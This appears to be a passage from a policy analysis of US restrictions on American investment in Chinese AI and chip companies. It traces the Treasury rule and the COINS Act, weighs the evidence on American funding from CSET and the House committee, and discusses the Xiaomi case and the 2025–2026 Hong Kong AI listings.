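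By 2024 the rules may have been influencing the Commission instead. Its recommendations shifted from named companies to whole sectors that November, 15 months after Biden ordered a sector-based ban and in the same month that the Treasury published the final rule.

The Commission had very little documented influence on the rules, and the similarities have other plausible explanations. It may have had private influence, since many commissioners are former congressional staff who probably know the people drafting the bills. But the fact that the Commission asked for restrictions first is not enough to credit it with the 2024 rule, particularly as it had not asked for the restrictions the rule contains.

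### From emergency order to statute

Trump returned to office less than three weeks after the rule took effect, and kept it. In February 2025 he issued the America First Investment Policy, a memorandum largely about foreign investment in the United States, which promised faster approval for investors from allied countries and tighter limits on Chinese ones (ExecutiveGov, 2025). The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration also began reviewing whether Biden's order on outbound investment contained "sufficient controls". The memorandum did not change the Treasury's rule.

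Congress made the larger change with the COINS Act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence law. The act gives the programme its own statutory basis for seven years, so it no longer depends only on emergency powers that a president could let lapse. It adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries of concern, and supercomputing, high-performance computing and hypersonic systems to the sectors. It also extends the rules to companies under Chinese direction or control, even if Chinese owners hold less than half. Separately, the president may impose sanctions on certain firms with Chinese ties.

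Congress kept the exception for listed securities and added one for investments below a threshold to be set by the Treasury. The law firm Covington (2025) judged that the act mostly wrote the core of the existing rule into law, and put the funding to implement it at $150 million.

The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations, according to the law firm Steptoe, and the 2024 rule stays in force until then. The Treasury published a draft on 22 October 2026. U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, from venture capital firms, banks and individual entrepreneurs among others. The department had used an upper limit of 318 a year to estimate the rule's cost. The lower figure doesn't show how many investors gave up on a deal and how many failed to report one.

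WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that the draft would replace the AI tests with a ban on American investment in Chinese developers of any AI system, whatever its purpose or training compute. The Treasury now calls any AI system a "super intelligence system". The ban would cover the developer of the small chatbot that falls outside the 2024 rule. The draft would also ban investment in much of biotechnology, including the use of biological systems to make medicines. Companies on the 1260H list could no longer receive American investments that now only require notification, which would presumably matter most to makers of less advanced chips.

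Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the proposed prohibitions uncharacteristically broad for the second Trump administration. However, Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, reported that the draft excludes stock market purchases and applies only to investments above $50,000. The public may comment until 7 December 2026, so none of these changes is yet in force.

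### Which proposals are now law?

Of the Commission's proposals, current law most resembles the 2024 one for sector-based bans. The programme has staff at the Treasury's Office of Investment Security, money from Congress and a duty to notify, but no separate Outbound Investment Office. It only partly follows export controls, because the Treasury used an export-control threshold for chip design but declined commenters' requests to tie the whole rule more closely to export classifications. The Commission also wanted the duty to notify to cover passive holdings, but it does not.

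Congress also enacted parts of older Commission proposals. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020, Chinese companies risk removal from American exchanges if American inspectors cannot check their auditors. Lack of access to auditors was one of the four grounds in the Commission's 2019 listing proposal. The COINS Act requires an annual assessment of Chinese firms on other agencies' lists, but not the automatic listing that the Commission wanted in 2021. The Treasury may, but doesn't have to, publish a database of companies that the outbound rules cover, which would be narrower than the database of military and Party links that the Commission proposed in 2023.

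The proposals aimed at ordinary shareholders have had the least success. Americans may still invest in VIEs, the SEC has no new power over index providers, and investors still get tax benefits on shares in companies on the Entity List. The COINS Act does not include the case-by-case review that the Commission and the Casey–Cornyn bill proposed in 2021. It also omits the Commission's 2022 plan to make American companies sell their Chinese assets in a military crisis.

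## Would restricting American capital slow these firms?

American investors took part in about one in six of the deals that financed Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published this estimate in February 2023, using Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding. They found 2,299 deals, 401 of which included at least one of 167 American investors. Those deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, which was 37 percent of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in that period.

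The $40.2 billion is the full value of every deal that an American investor joined. If an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, CSET counted $100 million. The researchers did not know how much of the total was American. CNAS's *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023) gave almost the same total, $40.29 billion, for 2015 to 2023, but attributed all of it to American investors. It also counted 760 deals, almost twice as many as CSET. The total could hardly have stayed the same with that many more deals, so the two counts probably use different definitions.

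### Following the money

For *The CCP's Investors* (2024), the House Select Committee on the CCP got closer to the actual sums by obtaining information from five American venture firms: GGV, GSR, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia and Walden. The five had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese companies that the committee tied to the military, to human rights abuses or to Beijing's ambitions in chips. More than $1 billion of that was Sequoia's investment in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. By the committee's categories, a little over $500 million went to AI and chip companies that it linked to the military.

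The committee considered its total a large underestimate because it had looked at only five firms. But the total may be too high in one respect, because it includes funds that invest in renminbi, and Sequoia told the committee that its own renminbi funds had no American investors. Walden reported most of its chip investments as ranges, so their total could be anywhere from $833 million to $2.2 billion.

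The House Select Committee on the CCP also examined index funds and other funds that hold listed shares. Its *How American Financial Institutions Provide Billions of Dollars to PRC Companies* put American holdings in 63 companies on or connected to American government lists at $6.5 billion in 2023. The largest, $1.1 billion, was in a property developer, and most of the other large ones were in telecoms, energy, construction and rail. The only company in the top 16 known mainly for AI was iFlytek, with $134 million, or 2 percent of the total. These holdings may be a good reason to worry about Americans financing Chinese state companies, but they provide little evidence about American funding of Chinese AI.

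Official statistics are even less useful here, because they generally assign an investment to the country where the company issuing the shares is incorporated. Suppose an American pension fund puts $10 million into a venture fund in the Cayman Islands. The venture fund buys shares in a Cayman holding company, which controls a chip designer in Shanghai through a subsidiary in Hong Kong. The American figures show $10 million going to the Cayman Islands, and the Chinese figures may show money arriving from Hong Kong. To avoid this problem, the House committee classified companies by who ultimately controlled them.

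Few newer figures are available. The roughly 100 notifications to the Treasury since January 2025 exclude prohibited deals and purchases on stock exchanges, so they cannot be used to update CSET's count.

### Would other money take its place?

Chinese companies can raise a lot of money at home. Among the deals in CSET's data that had no American investors, Chinese investors acting alone accounted for at least 71 percent of the value and 92 percent of the number. Walden once invested in Biren, a Shanghai company that designs AI chips. The Commerce Department put Biren on the Entity List in October 2023, and from January 2025 the Treasury's rule closed its private funding rounds to Americans. That June, Biren raised about 1.5 billion yuan ($207 million), mostly from state-linked investors, according to Reuters' *China AI chip firm Biren raises new funds, plans Hong Kong IPO* (2025).

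The usual reply, which the Commission also made, is that American investors' know-how and contacts matter more than their money. Lip-Bu Tan, Walden's founder, sat on SMIC's board from 2001 to 2018, and for part of that time also ran Cadence, an American chip-design software company. GGV set up a financial training programme with Tsinghua University and introduced Chinese start-ups to people in Silicon Valley. In KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, Emily Weinstein, a CSET researcher, stressed that Americans invest early, often before a company has a finished product. Their approval also attracts other investors, Chinese and foreign. CSET found that 91 percent of the American deals were at venture stages.

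It is plausible that American backing helps these firms, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because much of it consists of venture firms describing their own usefulness, which is how they win deals. A better test would compare companies that had American backers with similar companies that had only Chinese ones. Even then, the investors' effect would be hard to isolate, because good investors pick companies that would probably have done well anyway.

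The know-how argument may also have been stronger twenty years ago. The House committee cited Anton Malkin's finding that foreign firms supplied the original expertise and capital for China's venture industry, but that renminbi funds now manage the vast majority of the money. A ban cannot take back what those funds have learned. The committee acknowledged this limit for past investments but still wanted strong restrictions on new ones.

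Investors from other countries could also take the deals that Americans give up. Rhodium Group's *Two Way Street*, a study of the Casey–Cornyn bill, warned that allies might think American restrictions went too far and refuse to copy them, leaving American companies at a disadvantage. It estimated that the bill's broad categories could have covered up to 43 percent of American direct investment in China over the previous two decades. It also said that some allies might adopt similar restrictions, which would make American capital harder to replace.

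How easily other investors can replace Americans depends on the investment. When Americans had to sell SMIC shares in 2021, Europeans and Asians bought them, and SMIC lost no adviser. A board member with Tan's experience would be harder to replace. Both objections are therefore stronger against the bans on listed shares that the Commission wanted in 2021 than against the bans on private stakes that the Treasury chose.

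### The cost of political control

Burton (2020) made the free-market case in *Regulation of International Investment*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Burton argued that no government has enough information to invest better than millions of people risking their own money, and that officials have interests of their own. Burton also argued that industries that want protection from foreign competitors will claim that national security requires it.

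In the paper, Burton accepted legal limits on investment in technology with military uses, but said that officials should weigh the costs, particularly in marginal cases. Burton most sharply criticized interference with retirement savings. In 2020 the board that runs the federal employees' pension plan postponed a move to an index that included China after pressure from senators and the White House, though the board cited the pandemic and the nomination of new members. Burton feared that once politicians could exclude China from a pension fund, others would exclude whatever they disliked.

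The government claims that some profitable investments harm people other than the investor, and that market prices do not include that harm. This is a good answer to the point about information, because the government isn't claiming to know which Chinese chipmaker will earn the best return. But officials still need to know which investments are harmful, and Burton's doubts about what governments know are harder to dismiss on that question.

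### Lists, sectors and the Xiaomi case

Naming the restricted companies can limit the harm to ordinary business, because investors can check a list in minutes instead of making the enquiries that a sector rule requires. CSET recommended adding privately held companies to the NS-CMIC List and blocking investment in companies on the Entity List. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes a related view among opponents of outbound rules, that sanctions and export controls can already deal with the risks.

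Lists are slow, however. Walden and GGV had backed Biren and another chip designer, Moore Threads, before either went on the Entity List. A listing may not stop investors either. Walden legally put $35 million into SJSemi, a chip-packaging company, in October 2021, about a year after the Commerce Department listed it for its ties to the army.

The COINS Act combines the two methods. According to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), it requires Americans to sell their interests in companies on the NS-CMIC List and authorizes the database of companies covered by the sector rules.

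The Xiaomi case showed how weak the evidence for listing a company could be. The Defense Department labelled the smartphone maker a Communist Chinese military company in January 2021, mainly because it was investing in 5G and AI and its founder, Lei Jun, had received a state award for entrepreneurs. The law required the company to be owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the army, a government ministry or the defence industry. Judge Rudolph Contreras read "affiliated" as meaning effective control or common ownership, and found that the department's evidence fell far short of that standard. Makers of consumer electronics everywhere were investing in 5G and AI. He suspended the listing in March, and the government dropped it in May.

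The judge ruled only that the government had not shown the kind of military ties the law required, not that Xiaomi had none. Still, the case shows how hard it is to define a military-linked company. Military-civil fusion gives Washington a reason to worry about any firm with dual-use technology, but phone companies can have such technology as well as army suppliers. The newer 1260H list uses a broader definition that includes firms contributing to military-civil fusion, which makes listings easier to defend in court but less informative about what a company does.

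The House committee's examples vary in the same way. Dapu, a chip company backed by Walden, won an army contract as recently as 2021. RT-Thread, backed by GGV, appears in the same table because it works with companies that have military ties. Both may deserve attention, but Dapu is the much stronger case.

Better evidence is also hard to get, and officials in Washington will often have to guess if shareholders cannot speak freely about companies they partly own. One venture firm told the committee that its staff in China were "scared to death" of handing over basic information about its funds. GSR cited Chinese data rules when it declined to give the exact amounts of several investments.

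### What happened to SenseTime?

There is little good evidence on how the securities bans affected companies' share prices, financing or research, and most arguments rely on single cases. A convincing study would compare companies covered by each ban with similar companies that were not, around the date of the ban, and then follow their borrowing costs and research spending for several years.

SenseTime is the best-known case. In December 2021 it postponed a $768 million share sale and refunded investors who had already paid, as Fortune (2021) reported. The sale went ahead before the end of the month and raised about $740 million. The ban clearly disrupted the sale, but the delay was short. The case does not show what happened afterwards to SenseTime's cost of capital, which was the Commission's main concern.

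### The Hong Kong listings

Hong Kong has since provided a much larger test. AI-related share offerings there raised nearly HK$100 billion ($12.75 billion) between December 2025 and May 2026, about 55 percent of the money raised in new listings, according to the city's financial secretary, quoted in Xinhua's *AI-related IPOs raise nearly 100 bln HKD in Hong Kong* (2026).

Four of the companies listed within two weeks in January. They were the chip designers Biren and Iluvatar CoreX and the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax, and together they raised HK$17.7 billion, according to Caixin's *Global Capital, Chinese AI Converge in Hong Kong* (2026). All four used a listing route that Hong Kong opened in 2023 for technology companies that may not meet its usual financial tests, as Ng (2026) explained in *Tech pioneers flocking to Hong Kong thanks to revamped listing rules*.

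These companies needed the money. MiniMax disclosed in its draft prospectus that it had run operating losses since its founding and that its operations used more cash than they brought in. It lost $512 million in the first nine months of 2025 on revenue of $53 million. Biren planned to spend 85 percent of its proceeds on research and development, according to Yicai's *Chinese GPU Maker Biren Seeks Up to USD630 Million*. If outside investors had refused to buy, both companies would probably have had to cut their research or ask the state for more money.

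Under American outbound rules, an American fund that could not have joined Biren's private round in June 2025 could still have bought into its public offering six months later. On 23 December 2025, ten days before Biren began trading, the Treasury clarified how its exception for listed securities applied to new share offerings. Sidley's *Treasury Clarifies Outbound Investment Regulations with New FAQs on Publicly Traded Securities* (2026) explains that the exception depends on when the investor receives the shares. It can apply if they arrive after the listing, even if the investor agreed to buy beforehand. An investor who receives shares before public trading may still break the rule, as Debevoise's *The Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) points out.

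The companies may still not have offered shares to Americans. American securities law separately requires a company to register an offering before selling it in the United States or qualify for an exemption, such as the one for private offerings. A Hong Kong offering may therefore exclude American buyers or admit only large institutions. Once trading began, however, Americans could buy the shares on the exchange unless the company was on the NS-CMIC List.

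Much of the money came from cornerstone investors, who commit in advance. Zhipu raised about HK$4.35 billion, of which 11 cornerstone investors supplied more than HK$2.98 billion, according to the law firm Linklaters. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) names three of them, a Chinese insurer and two Chinese fund managers. Ng reported that cornerstone investors across the Hong Kong market also include local governments, state-owned investors and foreign sovereign wealth funds.

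Foreign demand was substantial too. Simon Yuan, who runs Citi's investment banking business in China, said demand for Chinese companies' Hong Kong listings was split roughly evenly between Chinese and international investors, with mainland money becoming more important (The Express Tribune's *China AI firms eye Hong Kong listings* (2026)). Yuan has reason to sound optimistic because he sells such deals, and his estimate does not separate Americans from other foreigners. Investors ordered 36 times the shares available in MiniMax's international offering, but in Hong Kong that part of a sale is for institutions generally, including Chinese ones.

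The listings show that a ban on private American stakes did not cut these companies off from capital. But Americans were free to buy the shares, so the listings cannot show how the companies would have managed without any American money. Shanghai is a better guide, because foreigners play a much smaller part in its market. Moore Threads and MetaX, another chip designer, raised 11.5 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion) there in December 2025. American export controls probably helped them, because Chinese customers who could not buy Nvidia's best chips needed substitutes.

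The next large share sale may be by Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, cited a Bloomberg report that the company was considering raising up to $5 billion, with Goldman Sachs and Bank of America among its banks. Constantin argued that Washington had restricted chips but not capital. That overlooks the ban on private stakes, but it is a fair description of the rules on publicly traded shares. American banks may arrange such sales as long as they do not acquire a restricted stake themselves.

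All these companies raised money during a worldwide AI boom, when investors had plenty to spend. Yuan warned that a downturn in American AI shares would spread to Hong Kong. American money might matter more then, because unprofitable companies would have fewer investors to turn to.

### Why the rule's own effect is hard to isolate

American venture firms were pulling back from China before the Treasury's rule took effect in January 2025. Sequoia and GGV announced in 2023 that they would separate their Chinese businesses, GGV shortly after the House committee announced its investigation. The committee expected the separations to reduce the flow of American expertise, but not necessarily American money, because American investors were still the largest source of capital for Sequoia's Chinese business that year.

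Beijing had also made investing harder. The Information reported that investors complained to China's securities regulator at a July 2023 meeting about delays in approving overseas listings. Venture funds make most of their money when a company lists or another company buys it, so delays make new investments less attractive. Police raids on foreign businesses and a broader counter-espionage law added to the risks. Dezenski (2024), in a statement published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, cited a report that foreign investment in China had turned negative in 2023 for the first time in decades. More recently, Li (2026), in *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings*, described how tighter scrutiny of foreign capital was making companies dismantle their offshore holding structures.

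Any fall in American investment after January 2025 might therefore have had little to do with the rule. But some of the earlier fall may have been an effect of the rule, because investors had known since at least August 2023 that restrictions were coming. AIMA's *Navigating US Outbound Investment Security Program*, a guide from the hedge fund industry's trade body, says that the regime has reshaped how managers invest in Chinese technology. AIMA's members are well placed to know, but this statement doesn't measure the size of the effect.

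Researchers could better isolate the rule's effect on American investment by comparing American investors with European and Asian ones, both in the restricted sectors and in others such as consumer goods. Beijing's policies and China's weak economy should affect all foreign investors to some extent. If Americans withdrew from AI and chips much more than other foreigners did, and showed no similar difference in consumer goods, the rule would be the most likely cause. This comparison would only measure how much American money had left. To learn whether the Chinese companies had slowed down, researchers would also have to find out who replaced that money and what happened to the companies' research.
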